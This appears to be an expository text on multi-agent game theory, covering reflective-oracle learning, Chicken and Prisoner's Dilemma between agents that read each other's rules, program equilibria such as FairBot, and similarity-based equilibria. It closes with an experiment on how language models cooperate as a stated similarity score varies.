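Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle, which reports whether a program's output probability is above or below a given threshold and may randomise when the two are equal. Their set contains every strategy that a program can compute with coin tosses and one fixed reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies.

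An ordinary program can't list all the computable strategies, because no algorithm can determine which programs always produce an action. The oracle solves this problem by filling in any missing action probabilities for programs that might run forever. Every program then defines a strategy, so a player can list all programs and give each a positive weight.

The best response to such a prior is also in the set, for three reasons:

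- **The forecast is computable with the oracle.** Binary search finds the action probabilities of each strategy on the list to any precision. The weighted average of these strategies is therefore another strategy in the set.
- **So are the values of the player's actions.** The player knows the game and can combine the forecast with the payoffs. Because of discounting, distant rounds contribute very little, so the player can estimate the value of each action, including its effect on future rounds, to any precision.
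- **The oracle can choose between the actions.** As in a game played once, a single query returns the better of two actions, or either one at a tie.

Each player's prior therefore covers every other player's best response to their own prior, although no player is more powerful than the rest. A deterministic best response always exists, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically not in the set. The strategies in the set randomise when actions tie, with probabilities from the oracle.

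### What follows in known games

Wyeth and colleagues combine this set with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Suppose the players know they are in a repeated game with computable payoffs, and each plays a best response to a prior over the whole set. Then for every positive ε, with probability 1, there is a round after which their play resembles an ε-equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about the future end up playing Heads and Tails about equally often, with no pattern that an opponent could exploit.

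Bayesian players have no general reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who might play paper because their opponent has usually played rock, whatever the equilibrium is. Mixed equilibria appear in their result because each player's opponents are learning too, and because the oracle provides the right probabilities whenever a player is indifferent.

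The 2016 paper claimed that this result follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, correct this claim. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not construct the set of strategies that the theorem requires or prove that the theorem's conditions hold. It also stated that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. Wyeth and colleagues supply the missing construction and proof. They also extend the oracle from two outputs to any finite number, so that games can have more than two actions.

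Part of the difficulty was that a program can approximate the weights in some priors only from below, and these weights may add up to less than 1. The weighted average is then not a proper strategy. Wyeth and colleagues replace it with a program that queries the oracle about its own earlier forecasts and gives every strategy in the set at least its original weight. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only this lower bound, not an exact average.

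### Why unknown games need exploration

If players don't know the game, they can predict everything they see and still play badly. Leike and colleagues show this with two Bayesian players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, or even that they have an opponent. The Even player, who wins when the pennies match, repeats Heads, Heads, Tails, while the Odd player always plays Heads, so Even wins two thirds of the rounds.

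Even could win every round by always playing Heads, and Odd could win every round by reversing Even's pattern. Neither tries, because each has a dogmatic prior, which gives very high probability to getting nothing forever after any departure from the current pattern. If Odd puts the chance of this at 90%, Odd expects at most 0.1 per round from departing, less than the 1/3 it already gets. Since Odd never departs, it never sees evidence against this belief.

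Odd's prior still contains a grain of truth, because it gives the real situation positive probability. A player who knows the game can be wrong about how the opponent would react but not about the payoff from each combination of actions. If the game is unknown, false beliefs about payoffs can also persist, and play need not resemble any equilibrium.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, makes the players explore. Each player draws one possible environment, which includes both the game and the other players, at random with probabilities given by their current beliefs. The player follows the best strategy for that environment until later rounds would contribute only a small share of the discounted payoff that remained at the time of the draw, then updates their beliefs and draws again. In the example, Odd would sometimes draw an environment in which reversing Even's pattern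 is safe, and would try it.

Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the oracle can compute, then for every positive ε, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response goes to 1. This holds in every computable game, including games that don't repeat. Wyeth and colleagues give a more complete proof, which requires prior weights that add up to 1 and that a program can calculate to any precision. The proof requires Thompson sampling itself to be computable with the oracle, since otherwise the players' beliefs would not include each other's strategies.

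In some respects, this result is weaker than the one for known games. Thompson samplers don't always play best responses to their beliefs, because they sometimes act as if an environment they consider unlikely were the true one. They also may not learn how to play after histories that never occur. The theorem compares a player's strategy only with the best one available from the current history onwards, so if exploration leads to a disaster that no action can undo, every strategy is a best response from then on.

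### How the result fits with the impossibility theorems

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the oracle's set breaks his third condition. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that goes through the list of all programs. In round t, it queries the oracle on whether program number t would play Heads with probability above 1/2 after the same history, then plays Tails if the answer is yes and Heads if it is no. If program t is deterministic, the two strategies take different actions in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the set therefore takes some action that this strategy would never take, which means the set doesn't contain the strategy s needed to prove Nachbar's theorem.

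Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes payoffs drawn from a continuum, and almost all real numbers are impossible for a program to compute. Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs. There are countably many of these, so the argument that ties have probability zero no longer works. The oracle can also create ties, because how it completes the programs that never stop changes the exact values of the players' forecasts.

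The distinction between computable and uncomputable payoffs matters because exact best responses can change abruptly at ties, even though every real number has computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. The following argument is original to this text. If Foster and Young's players rounded their payoffs to ten decimal places and acted as Bayesians with the oracle in the rounded game, they would learn to predict each other, and their play would come to resemble an ε-equilibrium. Each could gain at most about 10⁻¹⁰ more per round by using the true payoffs. The impossibility theorem therefore depends on players optimising exactly, down to differences that have almost no effect on what they earn.

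### What the solution leaves open

Players who learn still need a shared oracle. If Even and Odd use different oracles, Odd's strategy may be outside the set that Even considers, in which case Even's prior has no grain of truth. However, Odd doesn't have to use an oracle, because that set includes every computable strategy.

The theorems also give no useful limit on how long learning takes. If a prior gives a 1,000-bit program the weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the bound on squared errors allows about 35,000 rounds with an error above 0.1. These rounds can come at any time, so a player can't tell when the last one has passed. The bound also assumes exact answers from the oracle, which an ordinary program can only approximate.

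A grain of truth also doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, suppose each player assigns 99% probability to the opponent always defecting and spreads the other 1% over the whole oracle set. Cooperating in the first round lowers a player's payoff by 1 if the opponent always defects. Otherwise, the most the player could gain is 50, the discounted value of getting 5 forever, and 1% of that is only 0.5. Both players therefore defect, and each defection makes the other player more confident that the opponent always defects. Their forecasts are almost perfect from the first round, but each gets 1 per round forever when both could have had 3.

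These players also treat the opponent's strategy as independent of their own. Embedded equilibrium is a different solution concept that does not make this assumption, and it belongs with the discussion of the Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents.

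## Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that read response rules

When players can read each other's response rules before they act, a player who changes plans can change the other's response. So unlike the Bayesian players in the last section, these players can't treat an opponent's strategy as independent of their own.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, come from Hutter (2021), *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*.

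| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

As in the two-road game, each driver wants to do the opposite of the other. In two of the three equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each goes straight with probability 1/4 and earns 22.5 on average.

### Consistent outcomes and stable rules

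Let a and b be the drivers' probabilities of going straight, and f and g their response rules. If both rules are continuous, the function that takes (a, b) to (f(b), g(a)) is a continuous map from the unit square to itself. It therefore has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, so the two rules have at least one consistent outcome, whatever the payoffs are.

It is harder to say whether the drivers would want to keep their rules. A pair of rules is in equilibrium if neither driver can get a better outcome by replacing their own rule while the other keeps theirs. Any finite game has such an equilibrium, in which each player has a constant rule that plays their part of a Nash equilibrium whatever the other does. Against a constant rule, every rule amounts to a mixed strategy, so neither player gains by switching. In Chicken, "always go straight" and "always swerve" form such an equilibrium.

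Constant rules don't depend on anything the players can read. Players who use that information can do better than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game, or much worse.

### Acting, reacting and anticipating reactions

*Confusions re* and *My take on higher-order game theory* classify players by what they respond to. The table uses the second essay's numbering.

| Order | What the player responds to | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
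|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Swerves, which has the better worst case | Defects |
| 1 | The other's action or probabilities | Does the opposite of what it predicts | Defects |
| 2 | The rule of a first-order player | Goes straight, so that the other swerves | Cooperates if this makes the other cooperate enough |
| 3 | The rule of a second-order player | Picks a rule that makes the other want to swerve | Picks a rule that makes the other want to cooperate |

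If one player is exactly one order above the other, the outcome is always well defined. For example, a third-order player reads the second-order player's rule and picks a first-order rule in reply. The second-order player reads that first-order rule and picks an action, and the first-order rule then determines the third-order player's action.

In Chicken, the higher-order driver wins. A second-order driver knows that a first-order driver will swerve if it predicts "straight", so the second-order driver goes straight and gets 40. A third-order driver beats a second-order driver by adopting the rule "go straight whatever the other does". The second-order driver reads this rule, sees that nothing it does will make the third-order driver swerve, and swerves.

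In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the higher-order player can get most of the benefit of cooperation. Stiennon's example is a third-order player whose probability of cooperating is 51% of the other player's. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects), a player who cooperates with probability y against this third-order player has an expected payoff of 1 + 1.04y − 0.51y², which is highest at y = 1. The other player therefore always cooperates and gets 1.53, while the third-order player gets 3.98. With these payoffs, any share of at least 50% makes full cooperation the best reply.

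Threats work the same way. *Confusions re* adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a nuclear strike that leads to by far the worst outcome for both players. A player can adopt the rule "strike if the other defects, and defect if the other cooperates". An opponent who optimises against this rule will cooperate and be exploited. An opponent one order higher would refuse to give in to such rules, which removes the reason to adopt them.

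### Drivers of equal order

A game between two second-order drivers has no well-defined outcome, because each needs a first-order rule to optimise against and the other doesn't have one. If both assume that the other will react, both go straight and crash. A driver could instead work out the other's order and play one order higher, but two drivers who do this never finish the calculation.

Even if each driver has both a second-order and a first-order strategy, who swerves depends on whose second-order strategy we apply. If we apply A's to B's first-order rule, A goes straight and B swerves, and applying B's to A's reverses the result.

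If the drivers choose from a fixed list of rules, and every pair of rules has a defined outcome, they are playing an ordinary finite game. In an example original to this text, each driver chooses "always swerve", "always go straight" or "best-respond". Two best-responders play the mixed equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 22.5. "Always swerve" never does better than "best-respond", so the drivers can ignore it and choose between the other two rules.

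| | B best-responds | B always goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A best-responds** | 22.5, 22.5 | 0, 40 |
| **A always goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

The choice of response rule is itself a game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits to going straight with probability 0.37. They crash in about 16% of games, compared with 6% in the mixed equilibrium of the original game, and each earns 14.2 on average instead of 22.5. If the drivers choose among all three rules by logit response at λ = 0.1, they still commit with probability 0.37 and crash in 15% of games. In this commitment race, each driver gains by committing before the other does, but the option to commit leaves both worse off on average.

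*Confusions re* also describes a hierarchy for players of equal order, which it credits to Vanessa Kosoy. Each player's rule gives a random response to the other's current strategy. Applying both rules repeatedly produces a random sequence of strategy pairs, and the players draw one pair from its long-run distribution. The rules must meet technical conditions that make this distribution unique. Exact best responses in Chicken don't meet them. If both drivers update at once, "straight, swerve" and "swerve, straight" each repeat forever, while drivers who start with the same action alternate between crashing and both swerving. If each driver instead takes the wrong action with a small probability ε, the long-run distribution is unique, but it gives all four outcomes equal probability however small ε is. The drivers then crash a quarter of the time and earn 10 on average.

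Hutter tested learning agents in Chicken. Each agent could predict how the other would play against it, but had to ignore the prediction at least once in a thousand games. When both agents followed their own payoff gradients, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving. Agents using the LOLA algorithm also accounted for how their own choices would change the other's next learning step. The parameter η set how large they expected that step to be.

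Looking further ahead helped only up to a point. When an agent with η = 3 played one with η = 1, they averaged 33.0 and 9.8 respectively. But an agent with η = 10 got 0 against an agent with η = 1, which got 40. With a cruder approximation of the algorithm and a large η, both agents could go straight because each expected the other to give way. The claim that the higher-order driver wins therefore depends on its being right about the other driver's order.

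### Why optimising against a rule can be discontinuous

If the other driver's probabilities are fixed, any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This no longer holds when the other driver reacts to the mixture. The calculations in this subsection are original to this text.

Suppose A goes straight with probability s, and B's rule is to go straight with probability 1 − ks, where k measures how readily B gives way. A's expected payoff is

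(30k − 30)s + 40ks².

The graph of this payoff curves upwards, so the best choice is always s = 0 or s = 1. Swerving for certain (s = 0) earns 0, and going straight for certain (s = 1) earns 70k − 30. A slight change in B's rule that raises k past 3/7 therefore makes the best choice jump from s = 0 to s = 1. At k = 3/7 both are best, but s = 1/2 earns about −4.3, so the set of best responses is not convex and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply.

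A's set of best responses is convex again if A can toss a coin between two commitments and B responds to the result. At k = 3/7, A then earns 0 whichever way the coin falls, so every such lottery is a best response. The games with simulation involved the same distinction, between drawing one of several predictable robots and submitting a single robot that randomises. Stiennon's formal definitions allow this kind of lottery, since they have a higher-order player pick a lower-order player at random.

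The outcome can also jump when the rules change slightly. In the earlier example, where two players copied each other's probability of cooperating, full cooperation is no longer consistent if one player's rule is instead to cooperate with a slightly lower probability than the other.

Stiennon adds that no program can compute an exact maximum over a continuous variable, and proposes two substitutes. Best-of-n sampling draws n options at random and takes the best, while quantilisation picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the options. Both soften the jump at k = 3/7, because options near one end gain probability gradually as those near the other end lose it.

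However, neither substitute is continuous everywhere. Suppose B ignores A and goes straight with probability 1/4, so that every s earns the same. A driver who draws two values of s takes the larger, which is 2/3 on average, if B's probability is slightly below 1/4, and the smaller, which is 1/3 on average, if it is slightly above. This jump is smaller than an exact optimiser's. A logit response over all values of s removes it because the response's density changes continuously with B's rule.

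### Metagames and conditional strategies

The idea that one player might "find out" the other's strategy goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Nigel Howard developed it into a theory of metagames in the 1960s (Halpern and Pass, *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, 2018). At each level of a metagame, a player specifies a response to the other players' rules from the level below. The levels form an infinite hierarchy, which Halpern and Pass consider too complex to have been useful in applications.

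The first two levels are enough for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B chooses a rule that responds to A's action, and A chooses an action after reading B's rule. B adopts "do what A does", and A adopts "cooperate if B's rule is to copy me, and defect otherwise". If B switches to any other rule, A defects and B gets at most 1 instead of 3. If A defects against the copying rule, B defects too and A gets 1. The same structure has a pure equilibrium in every finite two-player game, because B in effect moves first by choosing a rule, and we can work backwards from A's best reply to each rule.

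Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, put all players on the same level. Each player chooses a function from the others' actions to their own. If these functions have a fixed point that every player likes at least as much as any other, the players agree on it and receive its payoffs. Otherwise they all get 0. Payoffs in the original game are never negative, so no outcome is worse than disagreement.

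Every finite game has a pure equilibrium of this kind. In the two-player proof, player 1's rule is to best-respond to every action of player 2, and player 2's rule is to always play the action that is best for it given those responses. Player 2 can't gain by changing its rule, because any other agreement would also pair its action with player 1's best response, and player 2 already has the best such pair. Player 1 can't gain because player 2's action is fixed and player 1 already best-responds to it. With more players, each player in turn takes account of how the players before it respond.

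The theorem depends on assigning a payoff to contradictions. In Matching Pennies, the rules "match" for Even and "differ" for Odd still have no fixed point, so both players get 0. This is an equilibrium because a player who switched rules to create a fixed point would lose. Bastianello and Ismail also prove existence for two players when a contradiction instead pays the average over the outcomes that the rules point to. In Matching Pennies the rules point to all four outcomes, so each player gets 1/2, the same as from tossing coins.

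They also prove that in two-player games, an action profile can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if each player gets at least their maximin payoff, the most they can guarantee with a single action. In Chicken, after adding 30 to every payoff to avoid negative numbers, every outcome except the crash meets this condition. Both drivers can swerve in equilibrium if each would go straight in reply to "straight". With four or more players, every action profile is an equilibrium outcome, because there are rules under which no single player can create a new fixed point and any deviation earns 0.

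### Program equilibrium

In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other programs' source code and outputs an action. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and its formal development to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and a player who submits any other program gets at most 1. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's general theorem, which allows only programs that always halt. Under this restriction, a set of payoffs is possible in equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by randomising independently and it gives each player at least their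 minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold them to.

An equilibrium must exist, since every finite game has a Nash equilibrium and the payoffs of that equilibrium meet both conditions. The theorem mainly shows how many other equilibria there are. It doesn't specify which one the players should choose, and programs that compare source code fail badly when the players choose differently. If two communities write slightly different versions of the program above, the versions defect against each other. The corresponding program for Chicken swerves against an exact copy and punishes any other program by going straight, so two versions that differ by one character crash.

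### Players who fear being noticed

Translucent players don't read or write response rules. They only believe that the others might notice a change of plan and react to it. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Let cooperating cost a player c and give the other player a benefit b. A player thinks that the other will cooperate with probability β, but will notice a planned defection with probability α and defect in return. Cooperating is then worth βb − c and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so cooperating is at least as good when

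αβb ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.8, α has to be at least 0.42.

In a translucent equilibrium, players are right about the probabilities with which the others choose their actions, and each player's strategy is optimal given some belief about how the others would react to a deviation. Capraro and Halpern prove that a profile meets this definition exactly when, for every action a player uses and every alternative, the others have some reply that would make the alternative no better. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies because a player may believe that nobody will react. Every finite game therefore has a translucent equilibrium.

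In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both meet the condition. One player cooperating while the other defects does not, because no belief about reactions could justify cooperating with someone who is certain to defect. In Chicken, the only pure outcome the condition rules out is again the crash. Both drivers can swerve if each thinks the other has at least a 1/7 chance of noticing a plan to go straight and would respond by going straight too.

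That belief is harder to defend than its counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma. There, a player who notices that the other plans to defect does best to defect too, but in Chicken a driver who notices that the other will go straight does best to swerve. The definition tests only beliefs about what the others do, not about what they would have done.

### Copying with a small chance of cooperating outright

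Two programs that can't compare source code could instead copy each other's probability of cooperating. Any shared probability is then consistent, so the cooperative oracle described earlier had to select one.

A small change to the rules removes the ambiguity. Let each program cooperate outright with probability ε, and otherwise copy the other. If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, then

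p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The first equation gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)(1 − q), and the second gives 1 − q = (1 − ε)(1 − p). Substituting the second into the first gives 1 − p = (1 − ε)²(1 − p), which is possible only if p = 1, so q = 1 as well. However small ε is, both programs cooperate with certainty.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, turned this into a working program, the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program with FairBot's code as input and copies the resulting action. Oesterheld compares it to Tit for Tat in the repeated game, with the unconditional cooperation corresponding to Tit for Tat's cooperation in the first round.

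The random exit also prevents the endless simulation that makes deterministic programs fail. When two FairBots meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so the chain of runs ends with probability 1 and has an average length of 1/ε. The last run cooperates, and every earlier run copies it. With ε = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and about 1% of games take more than 458. A larger ε shortens the chain, but a program that always defects exploits the FairBot with probability ε. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes the potentially long running time as a weakness of the approach.

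With the payoffs above, two FairBots are also in equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3. A player who cooperates with probability y against a FairBot faces an opponent who cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y, so the player's best choice is y = 1. The same program works in Chicken with "swerve" in place of "cooperate". Two copies both swerve and earn 30 each, while a driver who always goes straight against a copy earns −30 + 70ε.

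The rarely used default action decides the whole outcome, as the following calculation, original to this text, shows. If both programs copy with probability 1 − ε but defect outright with probability ε, the only fixed point is mutual defection. If A's default is to cooperate and B's is to defect, then

p = 1 / (2 − ε) and q = (1 − ε) / (2 − ε),

so both cooperate about half the time. In Matching Pennies the default hardly matters. If Even copies Odd, Odd reverses Even, and both play Heads outright with probability 0.01, Even plays Heads with probability 0.505 and Odd with probability 0.500. One of the two rules there reverses its input, so the influence of the default mostly cancels as it passes round the loop. When both rules copy, it accumulates.

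Hutter also tested whether learning agents would discover something like FairBot. Agents that followed only their own payoff gradient always ended up defecting. LOLA agents learned to cooperate, almost always when η was about three times the actual learning rate. When the simpler agents started close to FairBot, their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred learning steps. Against a FairBot that sometimes makes mistakes, cooperating unconditionally pays better than copying, because a copier repeats the mistakes and provokes more defection. The agents therefore copied less, which removed each other's reason to cooperate. Two exact FairBots are in equilibrium, but noise in their rules can move them away from it.

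With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. This is more than 1 when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations may multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random sequence. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε, and simulates the others with the early entries removed. Every simulated program therefore has a smaller count, and a program whose count is 0 acts without simulating the others. Such programs can reach any payoffs that players can get by randomising independently, as long as every player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. Without a shared sequence, no simulation-based program of the kind Cooper and colleagues study can reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

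### Cooperation by proof

The original FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, rather than simulating that program. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analyse such programs using provability logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version that searches only proofs of up to k characters in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

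When two of these programs meet, both cooperate if k is large enough, even though each seems to need a proof that the other has found a proof, and so on forever. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be a sentence that means "if Ψ is provable, then C". The argument has three steps:

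1. A proof of Ψ would give a proof of C, because the system can check that Ψ has been proved and then apply what Ψ states.
2. A proof of C would make both programs cooperate, because that is how they are written. So if Ψ is provable, C is true.
3. This is what Ψ states, so the first two steps amount to a proof of Ψ. By step 1 there is then a proof of C, which both programs find.

As with the copying programs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent at first, but the programs' design determines which one occurs. A mirror-image program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of this program defect, by the same argument with defection in place of cooperation, even though it seems more generous.

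The proof-based FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, whereas the ε-grounded one does so with probability ε. But the proof-based FairBot must be able to reason about its opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, even though a program can still run the network. Searching all possible proofs also takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that a program that tries the right proof first would finish almost immediately.

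The argument also holds for programs that randomize. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability r if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least r. If r is at least 1/2 and the proof search is long enough, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2r − 1, or r² if their random draws are independent.

The proof-based and ε-grounded FairBots can also cooperate with each other, a case that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so it cooperates whenever the proof-based program does. A proof that the proof-based program cooperates would therefore also show that the ε-grounded program cooperates, which is what the proof-based program is trying to prove, so Löb's theorem applies again.

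Other pairings remain unsolved. Critch and colleagues conjecture that the proof-based FairBot defects against its mirror image, which cooperates.

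## The Prisoner's Dilemma between similar agents

The agents in the last section could read each other's response rules, so an agent could change the other's action by changing its own rule. Similar agents may have no access to each other, but if they make decisions in the same way, each one's choice is evidence of what the other will choose.

In this section's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 1 for defecting, plus 2 if the other player cooperates.

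| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Two exact copies

Suppose the players are copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs. They must choose the same action, so each gets either 2 or 1.

Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an action by its effects. Neither copy's choice affects the other's, and defecting adds 1 to a player's payoff whatever the other does. The agent therefore defects, and so does its copy.

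In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an action by the payoff it expects given that it takes that action. Two copies make the same choice, so each gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe this as choosing the action that the agent would most like to learn it had taken.

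Causal theorists object that an action can be good news without causing anything good. If a gene causes both late waking and heart attacks, waking up late is bad news, but setting an alarm does not prevent heart attacks. Likewise, a player whose copy is going to cooperate would get 3 by defecting. Evidential theorists reply that no copy ever gets 3, because the copies choose by the same reasoning. In the 1970s, Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy as the predictor.

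The two theories agree that a programmer who writes one program to play both sides should make it cooperate, because the programmer's choice causes both actions. If two programmers each write the program for one side, they are in an ordinary game, and a causal reasoner would write a program that defects.

### Partial similarity

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who are similar but not identical. It applies to symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. Let u(s′, s) be the payoff of a player who uses strategy s′ against an opponent who uses s. Suppose both players use s, and one considers switching to s′. That player assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise stay with s. The strategy s is a b-similarity equilibrium if, for every s′,

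u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b)u(s′, s) + b·u(s′, s′).

At b = 0 this is the condition for a symmetric Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 it requires that the players couldn't do better by both switching from s to another strategy.

If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above raises its probability of cooperating by a small amount d, its payoff falls by d directly and rises by 2bd through the other player. Both players therefore cooperate if b is above 1/2 and defect if it is below. If b is exactly 1/2, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium.

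The change can also be gradual. The equilibria in the next table, except those in the first column, are original to this text. They use the payoffs given earlier for the two-road game, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0.

| b | Cooperates, payoffs above | Cooperates, earlier payoffs | Takes the bridge | Goes straight in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
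| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | any probability | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |

In the two-road game, each agent takes the bridge with probability 3/(4(1 + b)). Exact copies take it half as often as in the mixed Nash equilibrium, and each earns about 2.56 instead of 2.

Kundu and colleagues prove that every symmetric game with two players and two actions has an equilibrium of this kind at every b. They also show that, in any two-player game that has such an equilibrium, an equilibrium payoff falls short of the best symmetric payoff by at most 1 − b times the difference between the game's highest and lowest payoffs.

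### Where no equilibrium exists

An equilibrium always exists at the two extremes, b = 0 and b = 1. At b = 0, this follows from Nash's theorem for symmetric games. At b = 1, the players only need a strategy that maximises u(s, s), and one exists because a continuous function on a compact set always has a maximum.

Between the extremes, the payoff from a switch includes the term b·u(s′, s′), which is quadratic in the probabilities of s′. If this term curves downwards, the set of best switches is convex and Kakutani's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. If it curves upwards, a mixture of two best switches can be worse than either, so the theorem doesn't apply.

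Kundu and colleagues prove that an equilibrium can fail to exist in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1. The generalisation below and the smoothed version after it are original to this text. In the generalisation, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie t to both players, with t between 0 and 1.

**No mixed strategy is an equilibrium.** If both players use the same probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃, wins and losses cancel on average, so

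u(s, s) = t(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²).

When b > 0, the payoff from switching to s′ is therefore strictly convex in s′, because its other term is linear. Such a function reaches its maximum only at pure strategies. An equilibrium strategy s must maximize this payoff, since "switching" from s to s gives u(s, s), so s must be pure.

**No pure strategy is an equilibrium either.** If both players play rock, each earns t. A player who considers switching to paper expects to win if the other stays with rock and to tie if the other also switches. The expected payoff from switching is (1 − b) + bt, which exceeds t whenever b is below 1.

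The game therefore has no equilibrium for any b strictly between 0 and 1. At b = 0, the players randomise uniformly in equilibrium, and at b = 1, any pure strategy is an equilibrium because exact copies always tie. When b is close to 1, both players playing rock is almost an equilibrium. Each player's regret is then (1 − b)(1 − t), which is 0.005 when b = 0.99 and t = 1/2.

Kundu and colleagues found a narrower range of b with no equilibrium in a version of the traveller's dilemma where two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, with a bonus and penalty of 2. If b is above 0.4, two sellers at price 2 would each rather move to 5, because the other may follow. If b is below 0.5, sellers at any higher shared price would rather undercut by 1. Between 0.4 and 0.5, both are true and no equilibrium exists.

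Smoothing can restore an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. Add the logit rule's entropy bonus, H/λ, to each player's payoff. If the players randomise uniformly, a switch to probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃ changes the total only through

bt(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²) + H(y)/λ.

The second derivative with respect to each yᵢ is 2bt − 1/(λyᵢ), which is never positive if λ is at most 1/(2bt). The total is then concave, and it is symmetric in the three actions, so uniform play maximises it and is an equilibrium.

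Uniform play remains an equilibrium up to about λ = 1.39/(bt), where playing one action with probability 2/3 and the other two with probability 1/6 each does equally well.

For large λ, the smoothing is too small to create an equilibrium, as in the version with a penalty for randomising. Without the bonus, every strategy has positive regret, and since regret is continuous on a compact set, it has a positive minimum. The bonus can offset at most (ln 3)/λ of this regret, which is less than the minimum when λ is large enough. With b = t = 1/2, uniform play is an equilibrium for λ up to about 5.5, and the game has no equilibrium for λ above about 6.6.

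In this section's Prisoner's Dilemma, smoothing only softens the threshold. Players with the entropy bonus cooperate with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2b − 1))).

With λ = 10, this is 0.12 at b = 0.4, 0.50 at b = 0.5 and 0.88 at b = 0.6.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues designed their equilibrium to describe how language models behave. They asked nine models to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma above and to maximise their own points. They told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. Each model gave a probability for each action, ten times at each level of similarity.

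When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

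The six models' behaviour roughly fits the predicted threshold of 50%, and the models sometimes derive that number in their written reasoning. When Gemini 3 Flash reasoned for longer, its switch to cooperation became sharp, which improved the fit. Changing the payoffs also shifted behaviour in the predicted direction. When the experimenters raised the benefit of the other player's cooperation, the predicted threshold fell to 20% or 10%, and three of the five models they retested almost always cooperated above a point between 10% and 30%.

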